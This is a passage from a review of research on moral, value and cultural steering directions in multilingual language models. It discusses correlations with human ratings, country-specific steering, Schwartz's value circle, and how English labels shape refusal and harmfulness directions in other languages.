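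Hämmerl and colleagues extended this work to Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese in two papers. The earlier one, *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), used a version of the multilingual model XLM-R. The scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 with people's ratings from the study by Schramowski and colleagues, and at 0.92 to 0.98 between languages. But the model had been trained to give a sentence and its translation nearly the same vector, so Hämmerl and colleagues could not tell whether the agreement came from shared moral norms or from this training.

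For the later paper, the researchers trained a new version of XLM-R without paired translations, and a separate model for each language. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with human ratings.

| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, trained on paired translations | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| XLM-R, trained without pairing | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
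| Separate model for each language | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Without pairing, the correlations between languages within XLM-R ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. Correlations between the separate models were about as high, at 0.86 to 0.92, although each model was trained mainly on text in one language. This suggests that texts in all five languages reflect similar rankings of everyday acts. Some of the agreement may come from English, since the sentence training for every model used translations of one English dataset, and the verbs and questions were translations too.

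The direction also depends on how the sentence vector is made. When Hämmerl and colleagues averaged XLM-R's token vectors, the correlation with human ratings was −0.30 in English and no higher than 0.10 in any other language.

### What a high correlation can hide

The human ratings came from a single online study that did not collect data specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. The correlation of 0.77 for Arabic therefore measures how closely the model's Arabic scores match the judgements of that study's participants. Arabic speakers might have given different ratings.

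A high correlation is also compatible with disagreement about contested acts. Suppose that a model gives five acts these scores in two languages.

| Act | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Steal | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Drink alcohol | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Help | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Thank | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Drinking is acceptable in A and wrong in B, yet the correlation is 0.96 because the acts everyone agrees on have scores that are so far apart. As Hämmerl and colleagues point out, Schramowski and colleagues did not choose their statements to reveal cultural differences. High correlations were therefore likely from the start.

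Hämmerl and colleagues looked for differences by scoring film subtitles in English, German and Czech and inspecting the 500 sentence pairs with the largest gaps in each comparison. Most of the gaps looked like mistakes. XLM-R scored the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") at 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present, and "Ich erwürg dich!" ("I'll strangle you!") at 0.90. The English versions scored −0.69 and −0.62. The separate German model rated both sentences as bad. But one would expect errors among the largest gaps, and a real difference in norms might produce a smaller one.

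Other examples suggest that the direction may not be specifically moral. "They're dying to meet you" scored 0.73 in the English model and −0.31 in XLM-R, though the sentence has no moral content. The verbs used to find the direction had good and bad connotations in general, so the method may have found something close to valence, which includes moral judgement.

Hämmerl and colleagues also used the models to score statements from the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire and compared the scores with answers from people in the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic and China. None of the models reproduced the average human pattern. The models' scores differed between languages, but not in the way people's answers differed between countries. The human samples were a weak standard, since most came from universities and leaned towards educated, left-wing respondents, and in the three Western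 countries individuals differed more than national averages did. The models' scores also measure how good a statement sounds, whereas the questionnaire measures how much a concern matters.

German and Chinese scores correlated more strongly with English ones in XLM-R (0.95 and 0.94) than in the separate models (0.89 and 0.91), so sharing one model may make scores in other languages more like those in English. The correlation between Arabic and Czech, the two languages with the least text in XLM-R, fell from 0.89 to 0.78. A multilingual model can apparently remove real differences between well-represented languages and create spurious ones between languages with less text.

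### Moral foundations in Llama, Mistral and Qwen

A single direction from wrong to right cannot distinguish cruelty from disloyalty. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of the five original moral foundations in 14 models. Six were Western-made (Meta's Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B) and eight came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Half were base models, and half were the same models further trained to follow instructions.

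Yu and colleagues computed each direction as a difference in means, using about 200 short English scenarios per foundation. In one scenario for care, a girl laughs at another student for forgetting her lines in a school play. The comparison scenarios were about the other foundations or about breaches of convention that are odd but not immoral.

They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the base models, posts about a foundation scored on average 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations higher than other posts. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a random post about the foundation outscores a random other post 55 to 69 per cent of the time. This is better than chance for all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, but much weaker than the harmfulness direction, which usually ranked harmful requests above harmless ones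 more than 85 per cent of the time.

Yu and colleagues interpret these results as support for the view that morality has several distinct parts. The evidence is limited, because a difference in means produces a direction for any two groups of texts. Yu and colleagues also designed the scenarios to keep the foundations apart. They started from an existing collection and had a language model add more, with instructions to leave out features of other foundations.

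The strongest separation was in a Chinese-made base model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaging 0.59 standard deviations. Further training weakened it for all five foundations, while the same stage strengthened it for care in Llama-3.1-8B and for purity in Mistral-7B. These differences may not be cultural, because the companies' training methods differ in many other ways. All the texts were in English, so the experiment shows how a Chinese-made model represents English moral language. Yu and colleagues say it is unclear how their results would extend to other languages.

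Steering changed the models' answers to the revised questionnaire, and the effect grew roughly in proportion to steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 0.41 before instruction training and 1.42 after it. The strongest steering in the main experiments was a fifth of the normal length of the residual stream, so it moved the instruction-trained model's answers by about 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In Qwen models, instruction training instead reduced the effect to between a quarter and a half of its earlier size.

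These are best-case figures, because Yu and colleagues generally chose the layer with the steepest reliable response for each foundation. Their main results also cover only the foundation that each vector matches. A vector that made a model agree with every statement would therefore have passed the test for loyalty.

Another experiment partly answers this objection. A vector from authority towards care should raise some scores on a questionnaire about Schwartz's basic values and lower others, which a general increase in agreement could not do. The changes had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 cases. When a question about political ideology is included, the sign was right in 31 of 42 cases for the Western-made models and 37 of 56 for the Chinese-made ones, so a model's origin made little difference. Within Qwen2.5, the sign was right in all 21 cases for the base models but in only 13 for the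 instruction-trained ones.

### Steering and prompting in Norwegian

In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) compared activation steering with the much simpler method of telling the model whom to imitate. They gave six open models the Norwegian version of the original questionnaire and compared the answers with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Only three models passed a check on two control questions. The other three had average scores close to the human ones, but this was because their answers barely varied between questions or stayed near the middle of the scale.

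To measure the distance between a model and the Norwegian average, they used

d² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

where x contains the model's five foundation scores, m the Norwegian averages and S the covariance of the respondents' scores. The formula gives less weight to differences that are common among Norwegians. If the foundations were uncorrelated, a model one standard deviation off on two foundations and exactly right on the rest would have a d² of 2.

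Before each question, the researchers added a description of a Norwegian adult from a Nordic welfare state. This reduced d² from 3.65 to 2.05 in Google's Gemma 4-E4B, from 6.26 to 2.37 in Qwen3-14B and from 11.59 to 2.69 in Qwen3-8B. By construction, the respondents have an average d² of 5, one for each foundation. Even without the description, Gemma was thus closer to the Norwegian average than a random Norwegian would probably be. The description also mentions a "moderate" moral outlook typical of Norwegians, and the word "moderate" alone may have moved answers towards the middle of the scale, regardless of what the models had learned about Norway.

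Activation steering did much worse. Andersen and Dichas computed each vector from a single pair of Norwegian sentences and added it at layer 15. In Gemma, a vector for loyalty raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36, but it raised authority and purity more, by 8.4 and 5.9 points. In Qwen3-14B, vectors for two groups of foundations pushed most scores towards the bottom of the scale and increased d² from 9.0 to 31.5 and 38.4.

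The distance can be misleading. Steering Gemma away from loyalty, towards betrayal, reduced d² from 5.42 to 1.87. The vector brought the five scores closer together and nearer to the Norwegian averages, but that doesn't mean it made the model more Norwegian.

The comparison puts steering at a disadvantage, since one pair of sentences gives a much noisier vector than 200 scenarios. Andersen and Dichas also used the same layer for every model and chose the steering strength using a model that had failed the control questions. Their experiment adds measurements of all five foundations at once, which suggest that a crude loyalty vector mostly changes something other than loyalty. It does not test transfer from English, because the sentences and the questionnaire were both in Norwegian.

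### The same dilemma in another language

Even without steering, models' moral judgements change with the language of the prompt. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models on moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some dilemmas were translated from English or Chinese collections. Others came from UniMoral, which includes judgements from native speakers of each language.

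On UniMoral, models matched English speakers when prompted in English better than they matched speakers of other languages when prompted in those languages. The average score (weighted F1, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These scores should have been similar if the models had adopted the norms of each language community. On the dilemmas with Chinese judgements, the models did best in Russian, and slightly better in English than in Chinese. Translation cannot explain the gap on UniMoral, but weaker language skills could. Disagreement among native speakers could also explain it, because a model cannot score highly where they disagree with one another.

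The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues used another model to classify Qwen-3.5-27B's explanations by ethical theory. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common in five languages, while duty-based reasoning was the most common in Hindi. The researchers also tested whether the moral foundations valued by people in each community predicted the models' choices on the native dilemmas. No foundation did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. This evidence is limited because the native collection is small, with only 970 answers from one model across the five languages other than English.

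Results for older models were similarly mixed. Aksoy gave the revised questionnaire to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo in eight languages. All four scored higher on care in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. On equality, two models scored higher in the first group of languages and two in the second. GPT-4o-mini's loyalty and authority scores did not differ significantly from the human scores, but Aksoy pooled six languages for that test, so errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

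### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

A prompt in Chinese usually changes both the language of the dilemma and the language in which the model reasons about it. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the two by also asking models to reason in Chinese about English dilemmas and in English about Chinese ones. They used 847 personal conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection. Nine models completed all four combinations.

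Suppose a model condemns the narrator in the following percentages of stories.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 40 | 33 |
| Story in Chinese | 37 | 30 |

Changing the language of the story moves the rate by 3 points in either column, and changing the language of reasoning moves it by 7 points in either row. The real averages were similar. On the Reddit stories, the rate shifted by 3.5 points with the language of the story and 7.2 with the language of reasoning. On the Chinese dilemmas, it shifted by 3.3 and 6.9 points. The models were generally more lenient when the story and the reasoning were both in Chinese than when both were in English.

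For most models, though, changing the story's language reversed about as many verdicts as changing the language of reasoning, and on the Chinese dilemmas four models reversed clearly more when the story's language changed. The language of reasoning can still produce a larger net shift if it mostly pushes verdicts one way while the story's language reverses them in both directions. For example, 12 changes to leniency and 10 to severity give a net shift of 2, while 15 and 7 give a net shift of 8, though both total 22 reversals.

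Li and colleagues then asked which moral considerations predicted each model's verdicts. They had models rate how prominent each foundation was in a story and fitted

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁·care + b₂·equality + …

where P is the probability that the model condemns the narrator. The constant b₀ measures general severity, and the other coefficients measure how much each foundation matters. Across the language conditions, the order of the coefficients remained similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, while general severity shifted. If everything else stays the same, a fall in the constant from 0 to −0.4 lowers the chance of condemnation from 50 to 40 per cent.

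This resembles what Aziz and colleagues found for refusals. Many harmful requests in low-resource languages still scored above harmless ones, but too low to trigger a refusal. Models may likewise rank acts similarly in English and Chinese but condemn them at different thresholds. Li and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, so the parallel is only a hypothesis. If it is right, a shift of fixed size along a shared moral direction should remove much of the difference between the two languages.

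The leniency may have other causes. The instruction to reason in Chinese told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker", so it may have been playing a role, and the Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long as the English reasoning. Some models also ignored the instruction to reason in English about Chinese stories. Among models that mostly complied, the reasoning language had 1.6 times the effect of the story's language on the Chinese dilemmas, rather than twice the effect.

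The analysis also exposed a gap in the revised questionnaire, which treats authority as a single category. Results for authority were inconsistent because the Reddit stories mostly concerned families, while the Chinese ones mostly concerned institutions. Li and colleagues got better predictions by separating family authority from institutional authority, a distinction they took from Confucian ethics. A single authority direction computed from English family quarrels might therefore miss much of what the Chinese dilemmas are about.

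### English moral directions in other languages

None of these studies adds an English moral direction to a model while it works in another language. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) list as an open question whether an English vector would work in another language.

Their own vectors control how much a model bends moral rules in response to circumstances. They took English dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages, and made small changes to them. One version might spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, another describe the victims' terror, and another replace strangers with the narrator's family. For each pair, they subtracted the activity on the original from the activity on the changed version to get a vector u, and combined the vectors as

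s = Σ w·u / Σ w

The weight w is the increase in the probability that the model breaks the rule, or 0 if that probability falls. For example, if a change raises the probability from 20 to 60 per cent, the pair has a weight of 0.4. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the resulting direction at the highest strength made the model about 9 to 13 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. General abilities fell by 1 to 3 points.

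These vectors varied considerably even within English. When Sauter and Schirmer asked about the same dilemmas in three question formats, the cosine similarities between formats were only 0.20 to 0.50. If a Korean moral vector had a similarity of 0.4 to an English one, the difference might be no greater than that caused by rewording the English question. Any comparison between languages therefore needs a baseline for how much the vectors vary with wording within one language.

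English directions for refusal and sentiment steer models in many other languages, so an English moral direction would probably have some effect too. For a first test, researchers could add the English vectors from Yu and colleagues while a model answers the revised questionnaire, which already has official translations, including the Arabic and Japanese ones that Aksoy used. If an English care vector raised the care score in Arabic without changing the other scores, that would be good evidence of steering transfer. To find out whether the vector represents what Arabic speakers mean by care, researchers would also need scenarios that Arabic speakers had written and judged themselves.

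## Steering a model towards a culture's values

Even if an English moral direction worked in Arabic, it would not show how much weight Arabic speakers give to authority or fairness. Several groups have therefore tried to steer models using the differences between cultures. Some use the same directions for every country and vary the strength, while others compute a separate direction for each country. Both approaches can bring a model's answers closer to those of people surveyed in a country, but most of the improvement may not be specific to that country.

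### The same direction at different strengths

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) starts from a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map places countries on two axes according to how their residents answered ten questions from the World Values Survey.

| Axis | Topics of the questions |
|---|---|
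| Traditional to secular-rational | God, obedience in children, abortion, national pride, respect for authority |
| Survival to self-expression | Economic security, happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions, trust in others |

Chat models often refuse such questions or give answers near the middle of the scale. Dang and colleagues therefore used 600 dilemmas in English, each with two options at opposite poles of an axis. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the change. If p₊ is the probability that the model gives to the secular or self-expressive option and p₋ the probability of the other, its score is

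P = p₊ / (p₊ + p₋)

For example, probabilities of 60 and 20 per cent give a score of 0.75. The average scores determine the model's position on the map. As a check on the dilemmas, 65 people in Vietnam answered both the survey questions and a sample of the dilemmas. Their survey answers predicted their choices on six of the ten topics, but not on happiness or national pride.

To find a direction for an axis, the researchers paired each situation with one option and then the other, and averaged the differences in activation. None of these texts names a country, and only the steering strength depends on the country. For each country, they tried different strengths on held-out dilemmas and kept the one that brought the model closest to the country's survey position. In Qwen3-4B, they chose strengths of 0.15 for Denmark, 0.28 for Mexico, 0.35 for India and 0.45 for Vietnam when combining steering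 with a prompt.

They compared two prompts. One told the model only that it was a person born and living in the country. The other was a profile listing the country's typical answers to the ten survey questions. The table shows distances from the survey position, where lower is better.

| Model and country | No prompt | Country named | Profile | Profile and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, India | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
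| Gemma-3-4B, Mexico | 3.90 | 3.71 | 3.02 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-3-4B, Vietnam | 3.05 | 2.95 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, India | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Mexico | 2.65 | 2.80 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Vietnam | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.53 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-4B, India | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B, Mexico | 3.81 | 3.68 | 3.48 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, Vietnam | 2.97 | 2.78 | 2.87 | 0.30 |

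Naming the country barely helped, and in Llama it made the fit slightly worse. Adding steering to the profile usually helped a great deal, most of all in Qwen. Gemma, however, did better with the profile alone for Vietnam and Denmark. Adding steering increased its distance from Denmark from 1.19 to 1.63.

The comparison gives steering an advantage, because the researchers tuned its strength to each country's survey position but did not tune the prompts. The profiles also contain odd answers, perhaps because the conversion from survey averages to words went wrong. The Danish profile, for example, describes its subject as "not very happy", although Denmark regularly ranks among the world's happiest countries.

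### Where a single push can take a model

The two axes were hard to separate. When Dang and colleagues steered along one axis, the models also moved 72 to 81 per cent as far along the other. Suppose a country differs from the model by 1 unit on the first axis and not at all on the second, and each unit of intended movement brings 0.77 units of unintended movement. The model then moves along a sloping line that comes no closer than 0.61 units to the country, so steering at any strength can remove at most 39 per cent of the distance.

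Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are also correlated across countries, at 0.47. That may explain the models' coupling, but the correlation is only moderate, and some countries don't fit the pattern. Russia, for instance, combines fairly secular values with an emphasis on survival.

Steering also sometimes moved the models in the wrong direction. By construction, a positive strength on the survival axis should move a model towards self-expression, but a strength of 0.2 moved Llama towards survival in family, workplace and legal dilemmas. The same procedure moved Qwen's workplace answers towards self-expression and its legal answers towards survival. Steering may make the models less decisive, which would move their scores closer to 0.5. Because the models start out strongly secular and self-expressive, this would bring them nearer to India, Mexico and Vietnam whatever the direction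 represented. Negative strengths reversed the movement, which is evidence against this explanation, and steering with random vectors would test it.

Denmark is an exception. Matching it required moving Gemma towards self-expression, but steering moved the model the other way. The search for a steering strength to combine with the profile excluded negative values, so it could not reverse the direction.

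The intervention also lowered accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU. Gemma's score fell from 60.8 to 53.6 per cent with the profile and steering, though the profile alone accounted for more than half of the drop. Qwen lost 3.4 points and Llama 1.0. The dilemmas were all in English, so the results on them concern values associated with Vietnam, not the models' behaviour in Vietnamese.

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to sparse autoencoder features. It selects features whose activity helps identify a country, and uses the same set for every country at different activity levels. In an invented example, features for rice or baseball help tell countries apart, but a feature for breakfast doesn't because every country has breakfast.

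### Schwartz's circle of values

Two axes leave out most distinctions between values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed a finer scheme that arranges values in a circle by the motives behind them. Neighbouring values are compatible, so someone who cares about achievement is likely to care about power as well. Values on opposite sides conflict, such as thinking for oneself and keeping to tradition.

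Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors reproduce this arrangement. They used a version with 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart. If two values are k steps apart by the shorter route, the theory predicts a cosine similarity of

cos(k × 18°)

The predicted similarity is 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. For each value, the researchers collected questions with one answer that expressed the value and another that did not. They computed a vector for each value and subtracted the average of all 20 to remove what the vectors had in common. Then they measured how well the order of the 190 pairwise similarities matched the prediction.

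They compared seven ways of finding a vector. Four start from the difference in a model's activity between the two kinds of answer. The other three search for any vector that makes the preferred answer more likely. The table gives the rank correlation with Schwartz's circle and the percentage-point increase in how often the model chose the answer expressing the value.

| Method | Starts from | Match, Qwen3.5-9B | Match, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain, Qwen | Gain, Llama |
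|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (CAA) | Activity | 0.46 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| Sparse features (SAS) | Activity | 0.51 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Rotation (SphericalSteer) | Activity | 0.40 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| Curved path (ODESteer) | Activity | 0.27 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Direct optimisation (OPT) | Output | 0.11 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Preference optimisation (BiPO) | Output | 0.12 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
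| Simulated training step (COLD-Steer) | Output | 0.03 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Without steering, the models' activity had a correlation of 0.22 in Qwen and 0.24 in Llama. Vectors that start from activity recover the circle more clearly, while those that start from the output mostly lose it. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that output-based vectors can steer comparably well through shortcuts that ignore how values relate to one another. This holds in Qwen, where direct optimisation gained nearly as much as the sparse features. But in Llama, three of the methods that recovered the circle also steered far better than the rest.

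Behaviour under steering also followed the circle. With the methods that start from activity, steering towards one value tended to raise the scores of its neighbours on the circle and lower those of its opposites, relative to the average effect. A direction meant to strengthen only tradition would therefore probably strengthen conformity too.

Part of the match may come from the texts. Many of the arguments express several values, so neighbouring values could have similar vectors because they share examples. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation for the difference in means fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen, and the correlation for unsteered activity also fell. The match was also weaker in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, at 0.24 for the difference in means.

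A circle of this kind also affects the result of adding vectors. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) computes one vector per Schwartz value and adds the vectors for a chosen set of values. On a perfect circle, the sum of two neighbouring vectors of length 1 would have length 1.98, a push almost twice as strong as either alone. Two opposite vectors would cancel out, so a person who values both tradition and independent thought would get no steering at all.

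Schwartz's theory treats the circular arrangement of values as universal, and cultures differ in which values they put first. A model could reproduce the circle perfectly and still give tradition far less priority than people in a particular country do. Abootorabi and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to other languages and cultures.

### Shared knowledge and local answers

Bringing languages closer together inside a model can make local differences harder to preserve. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, give the example of someone asking for the emergency number. The right answer depends on where they live, and the language of the question may be the only clue. By contrast, a question about how much of the human body is water should get the same answer in every language.

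Han and colleagues tested four methods that align languages in Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers. They measured shared knowledge with academic questions. To measure local knowledge, they used questions about everyday life in different countries and removed phrases such as "in Greece" from them. The languages were Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

On average, every method improved the model's shared knowledge and worsened its answers to local questions. Training the model to prefer replies in the language of the question raised accuracy on the academic questions by 1.9 percentage points but lowered it on the local ones by 3.4. Han and colleagues call this loss cultural erasure.

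Steering towards English had a similar but smaller effect. The English vector is the difference in means between English questions and their translations. To recover local answers, the researchers computed a second vector by contrasting questions with and without the country's name. They tested both vectors at a middle layer of a model they had trained on translated instructions.

| Steering | Shared knowledge (%) | Local answers (%) |
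|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 46.9 |
| Towards English | 59.9 | 46.5 |
| Towards local answers | 59.6 | 48.1 |

The local vector recovered some local knowledge, so the alignment had not erased all of it. But at this layer each vector helped with one kind of question and slightly hurt the other.

### Why perpendicular directions help

The two vectors were closely aligned in the shallower layers but nearly perpendicular in the deeper ones, most of all around layer 28. To see why this matters, suppose a researcher wants to move the residual stream 2 units along the English direction and 1 along the local one. The English direction is (1, 0), and the local direction is either (0, 1), which is perpendicular to it, or (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it.

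| | Perpendicular | Cosine of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 2 × English and 1 × local | (2, 1) | (2.8, 0.6) |
| Movement along the English direction | 2 | 2.8 |
| Movement along the local direction | 1 | 2.6 |

Each adjustment does exactly what the researcher intended only if the directions are perpendicular. If they overlap, both movements overshoot, and changing the strength of either vector changes both movements. The researcher can correct for the overlap by using 3.33 times the English vector and −1.67 times the local one. This means subtracting the local vector to move 1 unit along its direction. Both pushes would also be larger than before, which increases the risk of damaging the text.

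Han and colleagues found that steering towards English worked best at layer 20 and steering towards local answers worked best at layer 28. Applying each at its own layer improved both shared and local knowledge. The two steering vectors are nearly perpendicular, which by itself is weak evidence that the model stores the two kinds of knowledge separately, because unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway. The separate tests at each layer are stronger evidence.

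The steering did not fully undo the losses in the most strongly aligned models, and Han and colleagues infer that some local knowledge is permanently lost. A different vector might still recover it. The experiment also uses one country per language, so Spain represents all Spanish speakers. *YaPO* (2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark of 15 cultural contexts, some of which share a language but differ in values and norms.

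The local vector follows a method from *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), which contrasts prompts with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Adding an English vector of this kind to prompts in other languages also made those answers more local. The paper also averages the vectors of several cultures and tests the result on a language left out of the average, to see whether one vector can draw out local answers in any language. These experiments mainly concern local knowledge rather than values.

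### A fixed direction for each country

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, tested country-specific steering on moral choices. Their dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. For each of 20 countries, they compared the model with local people on six attributes, such as age and the number of lives at stake. If d₁ to d₆ are the differences in how often each spares one side, the misalignment is

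√(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆²)

A model that is 20 percentage points off on two attributes and exactly right on the other four would score 0.28. These were in each country's own language, unlike the scenarios of Dang and colleagues.

The researchers built each country's vector by contrasting two sets of prompts. One set asked the model, for example, to answer as someone from that country who values a locally common trait, and the other asked for the opposite values. They then added the vector at layer 32 of Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, using the same strength for every country.

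| Method | Misalignment |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.454 |
| Profile of the country's values in the prompt | 0.452 |
| Fixed shift in the answer scores for each country | 0.439 |
| Fixed steering direction for each country | 0.430 |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | 0.403 |
| Average over six detailed personas | 0.364 |
| Dao-Sy and colleagues' method | 0.346 |

Dao-Sy and colleagues' own method asks the model to answer each dilemma as four personas drawn from survey data. It moves the answer towards the personas' consensus, then towards the average of the model's earlier answers for that country, without changing the model's activations. Steering, which they used as a baseline, performed worse and reduced misalignment by only 5 per cent. They acknowledge that steering might improve with a more thorough search, using several layers or better prompts.

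Even that small gain may not come from information about the country. Randomly switching off parts of the network, which involves no such information, produced a larger gain. So did making the unsteered model less confident by dividing the gap between its two answer scores by 3, which reduced misalignment to 0.420. A model that starts with extreme preferences can match human averages better just by becoming less decisive.

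The same doubt applies to the winning method. In two Qwen models, Dao-Sy and colleagues found that its results matched the correct countries' preferences no better than those of randomly reassigned countries.

### Steering compared with prompting

Steering worked better than naming the country or giving a profile of its values in both studies that compared them on value-laden dilemmas. In Phi-4, a fixed direction lowered misalignment by 0.022 more than a profile did. Dang and colleagues got much larger gains by combining steering with a profile and tuning the steering strength for each country. Prompting worked better in other tests. A description of a Norwegian adult outperformed activation steering on the moral foundations questionnaire, and instructions outperformed Manev's vectors for language-specific facts.

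The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice between the two methods. Averaging over six personas reduced Phi-4's misalignment to 0.364 when the persona descriptions were long, but one-sentence descriptions gave 0.460, slightly worse than no prompt. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), which tested steering on questions about cultural knowledge, found that changing the prompt also changed the best steering layer and the languages that benefited. Average gains across layers were below half a percentage point because steering had little effect at most layers.

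Naming a country may also work better in larger models than in the small ones Dang and colleagues tested. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with national survey scores for six countries, and naming the country reduced the total distance from those scores for seven of the eight models. The distance between DeepSeek-V3 and China fell from 314 to 189, but the prompts for France worked much less well than expected.

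A fair comparison would tune the prompt as carefully as the steering strength and test both on new dilemmas. It would also include vectors and profiles from the wrong country. If a Mexican vector brought a model as close to Vietnam as a Vietnamese one did, the improvement would have little to do with Vietnamese values.

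## Whose judgements the directions carry

Building a value-laden direction requires deciding which texts count as good or harmful. When researchers steer a model towards a country's survey answers, people in that country at least supply the target. For refusal, valence and moral approval directions, English speakers or models writing in English usually made the decision, and speakers of other languages rarely had a chance to correct it.

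### Where the judgement enters

The table lists who made each decision in the main experiments. All the texts were originally in English.

| Direction | Study | Source of the texts | Who sorted or rated them | Translation | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Wang and colleagues | Three safety collections, plus Alpaca for harmless requests | Compilers of the collections | Google Translate | WildGuard, on replies translated into English |
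| Refusal | Ivanova | The same | The same | Google Cloud, checked by Ivanova | WildGuard |
| Harmfulness | Aziz and colleagues | The same | The same | Google Translate | GPT-4o-mini |
| Valence | Laurent and colleagues | Words from the NRC-VAD lexicon | People who rated the English words | Automatic, keeping the English ratings | GPT-4.1, with spot checks by native speakers |
| Emotion | Sofroniew and colleagues | Stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The researchers, by naming an emotion in each instruction | None | The researchers, partly against human ratings of English words |
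| Moral approval | Hämmerl and colleagues | Questions built around verbs | Researchers, by choosing the verbs | Into four languages | Participants in one online study |

In the refusal experiments, a request's label depends only on its source. Requests from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, three English collections of dangerous requests, are labelled harmful, and those from Alpaca are labelled harmless. Aziz and colleagues checked their translated prompts by translating them back into English, but they acknowledge that this tests only whether the meaning roughly survived. It does not test whether people in another culture would interpret the harm the same way. Ivanova likewise notes that what deserves refusal can vary with culture, law and language, but keeps the English labels.

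Laurent and colleagues are the most explicit about the problem. They warn in their ethics statement that the vectors spread an Anglocentric definition of sentiment, and that the English ratings could override Javanese ideas of politeness. Their test was unlikely to reveal this, because they asked for Javanese prompts in Ngoko Lugu, an informal speech level.

The emotion vectors depend on what Claude associates with each English word. Sofroniew and colleagues read 300 of about 205,000 stories, ten for each of 30 emotions, to confirm that they conveyed the intended feeling. If a Japanese writer were asked for a story about the nearest Japanese equivalent of "proud", they might choose quite different events.

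### Why translated tests cannot show equivalence

Let E(x) be the label that English-speaking compilers gave to text x, and B(x) the label that speakers of language B would give to its translation. To compute a direction in B, researchers sort the translations by their English labels:

v = mean(translations with E = harmful) − mean(translations with E = harmless)

They then test whether v separates new translations, which they also sort by E. Neither step uses B(x), so the score would be the same whether speakers of B agreed with all the labels or none of them.

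Suppose a test contains 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests according to the English labels, and speakers of B would move ten from each group to the other. Two directions might then perform as follows.

| | Accuracy on the translated test | Agreement with speakers of B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction that follows the English labels | 100% | 80% |
| Direction that follows B's labels | 80% | 100% |

A researcher who chose between them by test score would pick the one that fits B worse.

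A model learns what to refuse from its developer's training, and Yoruba speakers might refuse different things, so steering does not solve the problem.

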